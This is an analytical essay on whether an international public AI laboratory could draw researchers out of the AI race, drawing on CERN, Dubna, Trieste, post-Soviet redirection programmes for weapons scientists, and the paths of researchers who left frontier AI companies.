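CERN did not stop its own members from developing nuclear weapons either. Britain and France, both founding members, tested their first atomic bombs in 1952 and 1960. John Cockcroft, who ran Britain's atomic research establishment at Harwell, supported CERN from the start. Francis Perrin, who succeeded Joliot-Curie as France's High Commissioner for Atomic Energy, helped found CERN and held that post while France developed its bomb. Both men seem to have had no difficulty combining these roles, because the CERN treaty's ban on military work covered only the laboratory itself.

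### From Dubna to the Chinese bomb

The Soviet Union and its allies founded JINR, the institute at Dubna, in March 1956. China paid about a fifth of the institute's running costs, according to Zuoyue Wang's *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976* (2010). The Chinese leadership had decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1955, so it was sending physicists to an international laboratory for basic research while organising a weapons programme at home.

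Wang Ganchang was the most senior of them. He had earned his doctorate in Berlin under Lise Meitner, who later helped explain nuclear fission. In 1952 the Chinese government sent him to the Korean front with a Geiger counter to find out whether the Americans were firing small atomic shells. He found no increase in radioactivity. In 1956 his institute in Beijing, already the centre of China's nuclear research, sent him to Dubna. He became deputy director there, and in 1959 he led the international group that discovered a new antiparticle.

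The Soviet Union had promised China a prototype bomb. In June 1959 it postponed the delivery indefinitely, and a year later it withdrew all its scientific advisers. The Chinese government responded by moving Wang Ganchang and other senior physicists into the bomb project full-time. Wang gave up particle physics for some 17 years and ran explosives tests.

Zhou Guangzhao went to Dubna in the spring of 1957 as a theorist and published 33 papers in four years. Xu (2024), in *The Scientific Brilliance of Zhou Guangzhao Will Shine Forever*, reports that the Soviet withdrawal made him indignant, and that he wrote to the responsible minister offering to give up basic research for whatever work the country needed most. He came home in 1961 and spent 19 years at the weapons academy. In one of his first important contributions there, he calculated that some of the data the Soviets had left behind must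 be wrong, which ended months of argument among his colleagues. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb less than three years later.

Xu, a former science minister who knew Zhou for more than 30 years, was writing a tribute, so he had reason to stress Zhou's patriotism. That patriotism was probably real, but refusing weapons work would also have been dangerous. In the late 1950s the government branded some 300,000 people "rightists", many of them outspoken intellectuals, and sent many to labour camps. Zuoyue Wang finds that few Chinese scientists refused to join the weapons programme. Some acted out of patriotism or believed that a Chinese bomb would help keep the peace, and others knew that their careers depended on the state.

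Weapons work offered some protection, too. During the Cultural Revolution, 106 scientists of the Chinese Academy of Sciences died from persecution, while scientists on the nuclear projects escaped the worst of the violence. An open laboratory abroad would have been safer still, but Chinese physicists could stay at Dubna only while their government wanted them there.

Dubna was only one of several sources of help for the Chinese bomb. Much of the early Soviet help came through direct agreements between the two governments, which gave China a research reactor and a cyclotron. Western universities had also trained many of the leading scientists. Deng Jiaxian, who prepared the technical work at the weapons institute, had a doctorate from Purdue University in Indiana, and Peng Huanwu had studied with Max Born in Edinburgh. By one estimate, 2,000 scientists returned to China from abroad between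 1949 and 1956. During the Korean War, the United States tried to stop Chinese science and engineering students from going home, but many travelled through other countries.

China would therefore almost certainly have built a bomb without Dubna. The institute gave a few very able Chinese physicists several years of first-rate research experience before their government needed them for weapons work.

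### Trieste and SESAME

In 1964, the Pakistani physicist Abdus Salam founded the International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste, with support from Italy and the International Atomic Energy Agency, so that scientists from poorer countries could do serious research without emigrating. Its associates spend a few months at a time in Trieste and keep their jobs at home.

Riazuddin, a particle theorist and former student of Salam's, was one of the Pakistanis who worked there. Histories of the Pakistani bomb generally report that in late 1972 Salam, who was also the government's chief scientific adviser, told Riazuddin and a colleague to see the head of the country's atomic energy commission. Riazuddin then led the group that did the theoretical work on the weapon's design. Much of this story comes from interviews given decades later, and people still dispute how far Salam supported the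 bomb. The centre did not teach weapons design, but Salam's arrangement helped good physicists stay in touch with their own countries, which also made it easier for their governments to recruit them.

The connection is much weaker at SESAME, a laboratory in Jordan modelled on CERN, whose members include Iran, Israel and Pakistan. Its accelerator produces intense X-rays for studying materials. Two Iranian physicists who had taken part in SESAME meetings, Masoud Alimohammadi and Majid Shahriari, were killed in bomb attacks in Tehran in 2010. Iranian officials said that Shahriari had managed a major project for the country's atomic energy organisation. Alimohammadi's link to the nuclear programme is disputed, and the organisation denied that he had worked for it.

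SESAME was still under construction in 2010, so neither man could have learned to use its accelerator. Their cases are evidence only that a scientist can represent a country at a peaceful laboratory while working for its nuclear programme.

### How governments get their scientists back

Scientists want to work at a basic research laboratory mainly because it keeps them at the front of their field, which also keeps them useful to a weapons programme. If Zhou had left physics in 1957 to teach in a secondary school, the weapons academy would have had much less use for him in 1961.

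To bring a scientist back for weapons work, a government also needs some hold over them. China had chosen the physicists it sent to Dubna, and their careers and families were at home. A Pakistani associate in Trieste had a post to go back to. In both countries, the demand came suddenly after a political shock. China lost Soviet help in 1959 and 1960, and Pakistan lost a war with India in December 1971. A researcher who joins a public laboratory in a politically calm year may not know what their government will ask of them five years later.

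Physicists at national laboratories also did weapons work. Lawrence's physicists at Berkeley had been doing basic research in their own country when they were asked to help with the hydrogen bomb. At an international laboratory, however, several governments can draw on the same staff, and some of those governments may be rivals.

Better terms of employment would help with part of the problem. Kowarski had an international salary and a home in Geneva, so France could not simply end his secondment and order him back. Permanent staff at an AI laboratory would have similar protection, and the laboratory could help their partners find work. It could also ask departing staff not to join a frontier company or a military programme for a year or two, although this would put off some recruits and be hard to enforce abroad. If Xu is right that Zhou asked to go, no contract would have stopped him.

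### Where AI differs from particle physics

Particle physicists had to change subject before they could make a bomb. Wang Ganchang moved from antiparticles to explosives, where the discoveries he had made at Dubna were of no use to him. AI researchers would have to change their work much less. A researcher who had spent three years at a public laboratory making large models cheaper to train could use the same methods in their first week at a frontier company.

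An AI laboratory would also find it harder than CERN did to exclude dangerous equipment. CERN could do without a reactor because accelerators and reactors are different machines, and anybody could see which one it had built. An AI laboratory could use the same computers to run safety experiments and to train more capable models. Its members could forbid large training runs, but they would need to keep checking how the computers were being used.

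The pull on AI researchers would also be more constant. China and Pakistan needed uranium, factories and years of political commitment before they could make use of a theorist. Frontier companies already have their computers and are always hiring. They can't order anybody to return, and most can't appeal to a researcher's patriotism, but they can offer a great deal of money at any time. Governments could still call their citizens home, particularly if they came to see AI as a weapon.

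An AI laboratory would face a sharper version of Kowarski's dilemma about money. Governments would fund it because they think AI will bring wealth and military power, and the closer its research came to providing either, the more each government would want to keep the results for itself. CERN's founders could let politicians overestimate the practical value of their work because particle physics was never going to produce a weapon. The founders of an AI laboratory would have to promise that their work was harmless without being sure that it was.

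Bloch and Weisskopf could leave Los Alamos for a university and still do physics of the highest quality. An AI researcher who returns to a university today usually loses the computing power that made the work possible. A public AI laboratory would therefore be more useful than CERN was, because it could give researchers a way out that physicists already had in 1945.

The choice of research would then affect how many people stayed out of the AI race. A researcher who spent five years developing ways to inspect data centres would be less useful for a company's next training run than one who had spent them training models, and so would be less likely to return to the race. But good candidates would see that this work narrowed their choice of future jobs, and some would turn the post down for that reason.

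## Paying Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, its weapons scientists had far fewer choices than the physicists who left Los Alamos after 1945, many of whom could choose between universities. The Soviet scientists' institutes could barely pay them, and hardly anyone else in the country was hiring physicists. Western governments feared that some would go to work for Iran, Iraq or North Korea, so from 1994 they paid tens of thousands of the scientists to do civilian research. Such programmes are usually called redirection.

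Much of the money went through two intergovernmental organisations, one in Moscow and one in Kyiv. The effort is therefore the closest historical test of whether a treaty body can draw scientists out of an arms race, though an imperfect one. Neither organisation had its own laboratories, so the scientists did their new work at their old institutes. The donors also cared more about keeping the scientists away from hostile states than about whether they gave up weapons work at home, and a scientist could take part fully without leaving that work.

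### The centres in Moscow and Kyiv

US Secretary of State James Baker and Russian President Yeltsin announced the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in the Kremlin on 17 February 1992 (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia signed the founding agreement that November. According to the US National Academies, the center's main aim was to give weapons scientists "opportunities to redirect their talents to peaceful activities".

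The new Russian parliament was not prepared to ratify the agreement. Schweitzer (2012), the centre's first executive director, explains that Russian officials found a way to apply it provisionally, and the ISTC opened in 1994. It was still running on that provisional basis 18 years later.

The United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine founded the sister organisation, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU), in 1993. It began funding projects in 1995, and the European Union later took Sweden's place. The donors and the host country sat together on each centre's governing board. The donors supplied most of the senior managers, while nearly all the project staff were Russian or Ukrainian.

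The fullest account of how the centres worked is *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), by the US General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal spending for Congress. By March 2001 the two centres had received $328.5 million for projects. The United States had given $159.3 million of this, the European Union $104.6 million and Japan $37.1 million, and smaller donors and private companies had given the rest. The United States provided about 72% of the money for the Kyiv centre.

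### How a project won approval

Scientists wrote a proposal and sent it through their institute to their government. The government had to approve it and certify that the team's senior members had weapons expertise. The centre's staff then passed the proposal to the donors, and each reviewed it separately.

On the American side, officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments considered about 1,000 proposals a year. They checked for conflicts with foreign policy, such as an institute's links with Iran. Advisers from the US national laboratories asked two or three specialists whether the science was worth doing. The officials usually turned down a project if fewer than half of its scientists were senior weapons scientists. They also asked whether the results could help anybody build a weapon, and rejected a plan for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once because the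 same technology could launch several warheads.

The donors' representatives on the governing board then decided together which projects to fund. Before a board meeting in Moscow in March 2001, American officials reviewed 148 proposals, found that 92 met their criteria, and had enough money for 31.

The first step gave every host government a veto. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian Ministry of Defence never submitted a proposal, so the donors could not reach their scientists. A government that valued its AI researchers could likewise block an international laboratory from recruiting them if the laboratory needed its permission. But Russia might never have let the ISTC into its weapons institutes without a veto.

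### How the money reached scientists

Every quarter, the centres' staff checked each project's accounts and then transferred money directly into the scientists' personal bank accounts. Senior scientists received an average of $20–22 a day, tax-free, when the average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. Their institute received a separate payment, capped at 10% of the project's total, for costs such as heat and electricity. Grants also covered computers, laboratory supplies and travel to conferences abroad.

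The centres' treaty status as international organisations exempted them from tax. Parrish and Robinson (2000), in *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain*, credit this exemption with getting money to scientists at relatively low cost. The US Energy Department ran a similar programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP), which struggled with taxes and high overheads. According to Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a summary of a 1999 GAO audit, one of the Energy Department's programmes had spent 63% of its funding inside the United States.

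### How many took part, and for how long

By the end of 2000, the United States had paid about 9,700 senior weapons scientists through the centres, and all donors together had paid about 21,000. Nobody knew what share of the Soviet Union's senior weapons scientists this was, because estimates of their number ranged from 30,000 to 75,000. The State Department told GAO that anecdotal evidence suggested the donors had reached about half. Schweitzer says that more than 30,000 former weapons scientists had taken part in the ISTC's activities by 2012.

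Most of the scientists did this research part-time. About 6,500 senior scientists worked on American-funded projects in 2000, and three quarters of them worked 100 days or fewer. If each scientist worked the midpoint of the range of days GAO reported for them, their project work added up to that of about 2,000 full-time people.

A hundred days at these rates came to more than $2,000, well above what the average Russian worker earned in a year. A scientist could therefore live on part-time project work, and the project agreements did not forbid doing nuclear weapons research for the institute during the rest of the year. A scientist who spent 100 days on a cancer drug and the other working days on warheads appeared in the statistics as a participant, just like one who had given up weapons work altogether.

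### Would they have worked for North Korea?

In 2002 and 2003, Deborah Ball of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the sociologist Theodore Gerber tried to measure the danger that the programmes were supposed to reduce. They surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes across Russia. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports that one fifth of them would consider working in a "rogue" state. The survey's examples were North Korea, Iran, Syria and Iraq.

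About half of the respondents had received Western grants, according to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington where Ball lectured on the survey. The main result, reported in a 2005 conference paper, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, is that scientists with Western assistance were significantly less likely to consider working in these countries, while Russian grants made no such difference.

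If Western grants worked only by relieving poverty, Russian grants should have helped too, unless they were much smaller. Western grants may have offered something that Russian ones did not, such as foreign colleagues, travel, and the hope of more international work. A scientist with that hope had something to lose by going to North Korea. This explanation would be encouraging for an AI laboratory because it suggests that people respond to good colleagues and a respectable career as well as to money.

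But funders did not assign the grants at random. Scientists who spoke English, had friends at Western universities or liked the West were probably more likely to apply for Western money, and they were probably already less attracted to North Korea. The comparison with Russian grants weakens one alternative explanation, that better scientists both win grants and refuse to work for rogue states, because Russian grants should then show a similar pattern. It does not rule out differences in attitude. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a later paper based on the same survey, covers respondents' views on grant funding and on the social responsibility of scientists. Those views could affect both who applied for a Western grant and who would work in Iran.

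The survey also missed some of the most important scientists, because Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy would not let the researchers into its institutes, which included the nuclear weapons laboratories. Many respondents may have known little that would be useful to a weapons programme. The State Department's ISTC programme paid for the survey, and respondents may have guessed which answers would encourage the West to keep sending grants.

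Saying you would consider a job is also very different from taking it. The National Academies' *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) notes that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets by then, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to look for better-paid work. But Parrish and Robinson report that two Russian firms specialising in air-defence missiles sent employees to Iran on false papers, and that Ukrainian missile experts reportedly helped North Korea with a test launch in 1998.

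Surveys of AI researchers could overstate how many would move to a public laboratory. If a fifth of the staff at frontier companies said they would consider joining one, far fewer might actually go.

### George Soros's $500 grants

The best evidence that grants changed what scientists did comes from a private foundation. On 9 December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million over two years to support scientists in the former Soviet Union. His International Science Foundation began with emergency grants of $500, about a year's salary for a scientist there. It paid the grants four months after announcing them, whereas the International Science and Technology Center took about two years to open.

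The grants were for basic researchers, mostly in the Academy of Sciences and similar institutions, and applicants did not need any connection with weapons. The results therefore show whether money kept people in science, not whether it got them out of weapons work.

To move quickly, the foundation gave money to every applicant who met a few simple conditions. Applicants had to have published at least three articles between 1988 and 1993 in international or leading Soviet journals, earned no more than $1,000 in 1992, and spent no more than three months of that year working abroad. They also had to promise to devote most of 1993 to research, but nobody checked afterwards whether they did.

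This rule later let the economist Ina Ganguli study the programme almost as an experiment. The published study, *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), counts more than 28,000 grant recipients and finds that the grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cutoff. The detailed figures below come from the working paper (Ganguli 2011).

Ganguli used the date of the earliest article to compare recipients with other scientists. Comparing recipients with everyone else would have been misleading, because recipients had usually published more to begin with. Even comparing scientists who had three articles with those who had two would have been unfair, since one article is a large difference for someone who publishes so rarely.

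Suppose two physicists in Moscow each published two articles in 1992 and one earlier article, the first physicist's in 1988 and the second's in 1987. They are about equally productive, but the first has three articles in the qualifying period and the second has two. If scientists like the first do much better after 1993 than scientists like the second, the grant is the most likely reason.

Not everyone who qualified applied, and name-matching errors made some people just below the cutoff appear to have grants, so being just above the cutoff raised the share with a grant by only about 15 percentage points. People above the cutoff, including those without grants, published on average about 0.4 more articles between 1994 and 1997 than those below it. If the grants explain that difference, each extra recipient must have published more than 2.5 additional articles. Ganguli's main estimate, which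 also allows for trends on both sides of the cutoff, is somewhat lower.

| Outcome | Scientists just below the cutoff | Estimated effect of a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Articles, 1994–1997 | 1.7 | 1.9 more |
| Articles, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | 2.9 more |
| Still publishing, 1998–2002 | 50% | 40 percentage points more |

To check whether the method could show a gain where there should be none, Ganguli repeated the comparison for scientists who had just reached or just missed four articles, all of whom qualified for a grant. Neither grants nor later publications jumped at that false cutoff. In another comparison, scientists who were just eligible, whether or not they took the money, increased their publication rate by about 20% a year relative to those who just missed out. By her rough calculation, Soros paid about $100 for each extra article by scientists at the real cutoff.

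The sizes of the effects are less certain than their direction, because the estimates rely on the small share of people whose grant depended on the date of one article. The measure of leaving science is also rough. Ganguli counted people as having stayed if they published at least once in the period, so a physicist who moved to secret military research would have appeared to leave.

The effects on emigration were mixed. In theory, a $500 grant could pay for a plane ticket or remove the need to leave. Ganguli found no significant effect overall, but among Moscow scientists who were still publishing, a grant lowered emigration by about 32 percentage points. The foundation also gave $1,000 to the research teams of about 2,000 top scientists, and those grants seem to have made it easier for the team leaders to emigrate. The money kept the leaders productive, which probably made them more attractive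 to foreign universities.

The results for the $500 grants apply to scientists who had published about three articles in five years. The most productive people often had better offers. Ganguli's *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, a study of more than 15,000 Russian scientists, finds that those who emigrated were younger and more productive than those who stayed. Close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers moved to the United States in the 1990s, according to Ganguli's *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge* (2014). An AI laboratory would be trying to recruit the kind of people who left, and Soros's results at the cutoff are little evidence of what would change their minds.

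### What the auditors found

GAO's 2001 audit of the science centres was fairly favourable about how they handled money. The auditors visited nine institutes, looked at 35 projects and found that the centres followed their own monitoring rules. In the most serious violation that officials in Kyiv had found, a scientist claimed pay for time he had spent in hospital, which he later repaid. Technical auditors thought scientists on many projects had probably worked more hours than they claimed.

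The auditors could find out very little about what the scientists did outside the projects, which was the more important question. They could see only project records, and had to give institutes 20 to 35 days' notice before a visit. The State Department replied that following scientists outside the projects would be impractical, but that it kept in touch with many current and former participants. It also defended the local monitors, most of whom were former Soviet weapons scientists, as committed to the centres' aims.

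GAO was much harsher about the Energy Department's purely American programme, IPP. In December 2007 it reported that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists in 97 IPP projects claimed no weapons experience. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes said the programme helped them attract and keep younger scientists. Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008) reports that the department claimed to have created more than 2,700 long-term private-sector jobs, but relied on partner companies and foreign institutes for the count and did not check their figures.

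These findings suggest that redirection can achieve the opposite of its aim. A struggling weapons institute that can offer young physicists foreign pay is more likely to survive, and it will have young staff when its own government has money again. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official quoted in The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits 1Bln Aid for Weapons Program*, thinks that by supporting weapons institutes the ISTC probably undid whatever good it had done.

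Defenders of the programmes reply that critics are judging the 1990s by what happened later. Matthew Bunn of Harvard told the same newspaper that the ISTC had been a lifeline for people who might have become desperate enough to sell their services elsewhere. His colleague Kevin Ryan, a retired American general, accepted that the aid might have helped Russian military institutes but thought the institutes posed little threat to the United States compared with the programmes of Iran and North Korea. Ryan's view looks less convincing since Russia's invasion of Ukraine than it did in 2011, though nobody has shown that the grants made much difference to the Russian weapons used there.

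Congress objected in 2008 that institutes receiving American aid had also worked on Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant. The Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise* points out that critics used this to claim, inaccurately, that the United States was funding an Iranian weapons programme.

The same article explains why the programmes drifted away from finding people new careers. Officials distinguished "engagement", which meant paying scientists for a temporary project, from "redirection" in the strict sense, which meant finding them permanent jobs outside the weapons complex. Engagement was much easier and produced impressive numbers for Congress. The programmes could report engaging tens of thousands of scientists, but they never created more than a few thousand jobs. They also began to include younger researchers who enjoyed foreign collaborations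 and intended to stay in weapons institutes.

Permanent jobs were hard to create even when governments tried. When the US Defense Department tried to convert weapons factories to civilian work, it chose American business partners on price, so some advanced laboratories ended up making cheap consumer goods, which one scientist compared to asking the nuclear weapons designers of Los Alamos to make nappies. In 1998 the US Energy Department began a programme to create 30,000 to 50,000 jobs in Russia's ten closed nuclear cities within five to seven years. Congress gave the programme a quarter of the $30 million requested for 2000, and it later closed after some of its main projects failed.

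The political scientist Sharon Weiner (2011), in *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*, estimates that the United States spent more than $1.2 billion on these efforts between 1991 and 2008. She concludes that they converted little of the Soviet weapons complex to civilian work, but gave scientists a vital income in the worst years. She blames the failure mostly on the American departments, which defined success to suit themselves.

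It is even harder to say whether the programmes stopped knowledge from spreading. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* judged the centre's first two years a success. But GAO (2001) told Congress that the State and Energy departments had difficulty showing conclusively that they were preventing this spread. Scientists did not move to hostile states in large numbers. That might have been true even without the grants, because a Russian physicist who wanted to emigrate could often go to America or Israel, and most would surely have preferred either to North Korea.

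An AI laboratory that announced how many company researchers it had "engaged" would cause the same confusion. A visiting fellowship might produce excellent science without taking anyone out of the race. To judge the laboratory's effect on the race, governments would need to know how many people stopped frontier work when they joined and what they were doing five years later.

### Why Russia withdrew

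President Medvedev signed a decree on 11 August 2010 to withdraw Russia from the ISTC, and gave no explanation. His government formally notified the other members in July 2011. The Moscow office closed in July 2015 and the secretariat moved to Astana, Kazakhstan, according to ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*. Parliament had never ratified the founding agreement, so the president did not need its approval to withdraw.

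Russian officials said the centre had done its job. Sergei Kislyak, the ambassador in Washington, who had helped negotiate the centre's founding, told The Moscow Times, "The mission has been accomplished." By then Russia had almost $500 billion in currency reserves, and its government found foreign aid embarrassing. Russia's security service had also long worried that scientists would reveal state secrets to their American colleagues.

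Schweitzer thinks the main reason for the withdrawal was probably that the centre had no one powerful in the Russian government to defend it. The state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, had once been its patron but had turned to more profitable business. Some officials had come to call the ISTC a competitor. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* links the withdrawal to Russian scientists' general loss of political influence.

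American programmes had added to the mistrust. Several asked separately to visit the same secret sites and then produced few jobs, which convinced some Russians that the visitors had come to spy. The centre's director, Adriaan van der Meer, still had 355 Russian projects to wind down, worth about $155 million. He hoped the centre's work could continue in Russia in some form, and said it would be "very silly" to destroy what donors had built with more than $1 billion.

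In January 2026 the Trump administration included the Ukrainian centre among 66 international organisations that the United States would leave. The United States had provided most of the centre's money. Russia had already left the other centre once it no longer needed the funding.

Russia accepted foreign supervision of some of its best scientists while it was too poor to employ them properly, and lost interest as it recovered. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is in that position with AI. Either might join an international laboratory for other reasons, such as fear of an accident, but the ISTC's history suggests that a government's commitment could weaken once it believed it could manage alone.

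### Why small sums were enough

The payments were tiny by Western standards, but they worked because salaries had collapsed. Sharon Weiner puts average pay in the nuclear weapons workforce in the mid-1990s at about $30 a month, and it did not always arrive. In October 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of one of Russia's two main nuclear weapons design centres, killed himself. His staff had gone five months without pay. PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars of the region, mentions reports of nuclear physicists going on hunger strike and looking for work as tram operators.

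Ganguli's study suggests that a small grant does much less to keep scientists in research when they have other options, even in a country whose economy has collapsed. Outside Moscow, the $500 grants greatly increased the share of scientists who stayed in science. She found no such effect in Moscow, the richest city, where private jobs paid better, prices were higher and more foreign foundations had offices. The estimates for the separate groups are less precise than those for the whole sample, but the pattern is what one would expect.

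AI researchers at frontier companies in 2026 are much further from poverty than physicists in Moscow were. The centres paid senior scientists about five times the average Russian wage. Five times the average American wage is roughly $350,000 a year, which many frontier researchers already earn before counting their shares. Soros's 28,000 individual grants cost about $14 million in total, which would employ about five people for a year at the highest level of pay in the earlier budget for an AI laboratory.

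Employers' interests also differ. A Russian institute director had good reason to let staff spend 100 days a year on a foreign project, because it kept them fed and helped heat the building. A frontier AI company would gain nothing from a similar arrangement and would worry about its secrets. So a public AI laboratory would usually have to persuade researchers to quit their jobs, which most of the scientists in these programmes never had to do.

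If Ball and Gerber are right that Western grants had an effect that Russian grants did not, then scientists may have valued belonging to an international community as well as the money. AI researchers who dislike the race might value belonging to one too. But the weapons scientists also badly needed the income, and nobody has tested whether such a community would be enough to attract people who would have to take a large pay cut.

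The closest modern parallel would be sudden job losses at the frontier companies, either because investors lost faith in AI or because governments agreed on a treaty limiting the largest training runs. Researchers might then accept an ordinary public salary, and governments would have a strong reason to stop them from taking their skills to a country outside the treaty. A laboratory would need to be ready before the jobs disappeared. Several institute directors told GAO that about half of their staff, mostly junior scientists, technicians and support workers, had left within two years of the Soviet collapse, before the ISTC had paid for its first project.

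## Where AI researchers who left have gone

AI researchers can leave their employers far more easily than Soviet weapons scientists could, but many who leave go straight to a rival. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that uses public information to track 20,900 people in such jobs at ten companies. A public laboratory with 500 researchers would need to recruit only about 2.4% of the people Zeki Data tracks.

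The other 40% of the people who left DeepMind went elsewhere, and some of them may have left the race. Over the past decade, researchers who disliked where AI was heading have founded companies, joined non-profits and government institutes, or stayed in universities. The new companies have attracted by far the most money, and the two most successful are now among the leaders of the race.

### OpenAI

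In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up programme Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to say that stopping the development of AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. That December the two men and a group of researchers announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that would publish its work and would not need to make money. Donors pledged $1 billion.

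Some leading researchers accepted less money to join OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, who left Google to direct OpenAI's research, told the New York Times in 2018 that he had turned down offers worth several times what he accepted, and that others had done the same. OpenAI still paid him more than $1.9 million in 2016, but his choice is good evidence that a laboratory with a public mission can hire some of the best people for less than companies would pay.

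OpenAI then ran short of money for compute. Donors gave only about $130 million of the $1 billion they had pledged. In 2017 OpenAI's leaders tried to estimate how much computing power AGI would take, and concluded they would have to raise billions a year. Musk left the board in February 2018 and wrote to his former colleagues that December, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

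Hardly any donor could give that much. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's main supplier of computing power. OpenAI started selling access to its models in 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google was then trying to catch up with OpenAI, which had been founded partly to keep Google from controlling AI.

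OpenAI's founders had seen the danger of a race. In its 2018 charter, the company promised that if another careful project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. But OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and it does not seem to have ever acted on this promise.

A treaty like CERN's would have made it much harder for OpenAI to bring in investors, because every member state would have had to agree to change the laboratory's purpose. But it would not have provided the billions of dollars that investors did. OpenAI might have stayed a small public laboratory, and Sutskever might have gone back to Google.

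### Anthropic

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI and came to disagree with its leaders about how to develop powerful AI safely. He resigned at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. He had given up on trying to change OpenAI from inside, but he did not want to leave frontier AI.

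Anthropic's founders expected some of the most serious dangers to appear only in very capable models, so they thought a safety laboratory needed such models to study. The company raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022. By the summer of 2022 it had an early version of its chatbot, Claude, but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

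In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a document Anthropic had prepared for investors. The company wanted to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. It predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. That autumn Amazon and Google promised Anthropic a combined total of up to $6 billion.

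Anthropic has paid for a lot of safety research that might not have happened at OpenAI, so its founders achieved something by leaving, but the people who moved were all still in the AI race.

OpenAI and Anthropic became commercial in much the same way. Researchers who wanted to handle powerful AI responsibly decided that they needed the most powerful models to do it, found that only investors would pay for enough compute, and then had to sell products. A treaty laboratory with public funding would not need investors. But if its scientists also decided that they had to train frontier models, its costs would rise as fast as the companies', and governments would start asking what they were getting for their money.

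### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, one of about a dozen top researchers to leave in the first months of that year, according to The Economist's *The AI brain drain affecting big tech such as Meta*. In June he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. To avoid the pressure that had changed OpenAI, they planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence.

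Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, reports that SSI raised $1 billion from investors within four months and later reached a valuation of $32 billion. In June 2025 Gross left for Meta, which had tried and failed to buy SSI.

In July 2026 Nvidia made what it called a "substantial investment" in SSI. Neither company gave the amount, but Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever's AI venture* cites a Bloomberg report of $5 billion. SSI had until then relied mainly on Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects to have ten times as much compute within 12 months. Sutskever said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". About two years after OpenAI was founded, its leaders had also decided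 that they needed far more compute.

SSI's researchers have no customers and no product launches, which would appeal to many people at Google. But SSI says on its website that it wants to advance AI's capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them, and it aims to build superintelligence, as the leading companies do. A researcher who thinks that nobody should build superintelligence yet would gain nothing by moving there. Outsiders also cannot judge whether SSI's methods are safer, because it guards its research closely and has not shown it to the public, though Nvidia got an unusual look before investing.

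### The newer research start-ups

Investors call companies like SSI "neolabs", meaning start-ups that put long-term research ahead of immediate profit. Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised a total of $23 billion, an average of about $800 million each. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, and only slightly more than half had published any code. *The Rise of the NeoLab*, an essay by Radical Ventures, which invests in such companies, gives larger figures of more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion over three years.

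Many of the founders want to move away from the standard way of building AI. According to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*, a large group of leading researchers think that models like ChatGPT have hit a dead end and will never match human intelligence. Changing methods doesn't necessarily take the founders out of the race, though, because a start-up that finds a better method can sell it to a frontier company or become one.

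Flapping Airplanes, for example, is looking for ways to train models with much less data and compute. Ben Spector took leave from his doctorate at Stanford to run it. Ámbito's *Neolabs* reports that it raised $180 million in January 2026 and another $1 billion that autumn. If it succeeds, frontier models will become cheaper to train, which will probably intensify the race.

Some people who leave Anthropic also start companies. Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta left in December 2025 to found Mirendil, which aims to use AI to advance fields such as biology and materials science, according to The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research*. They were negotiating a $1 billion valuation. A public laboratory could have offered them similar work, but it could hardly have matched the financial prospects.

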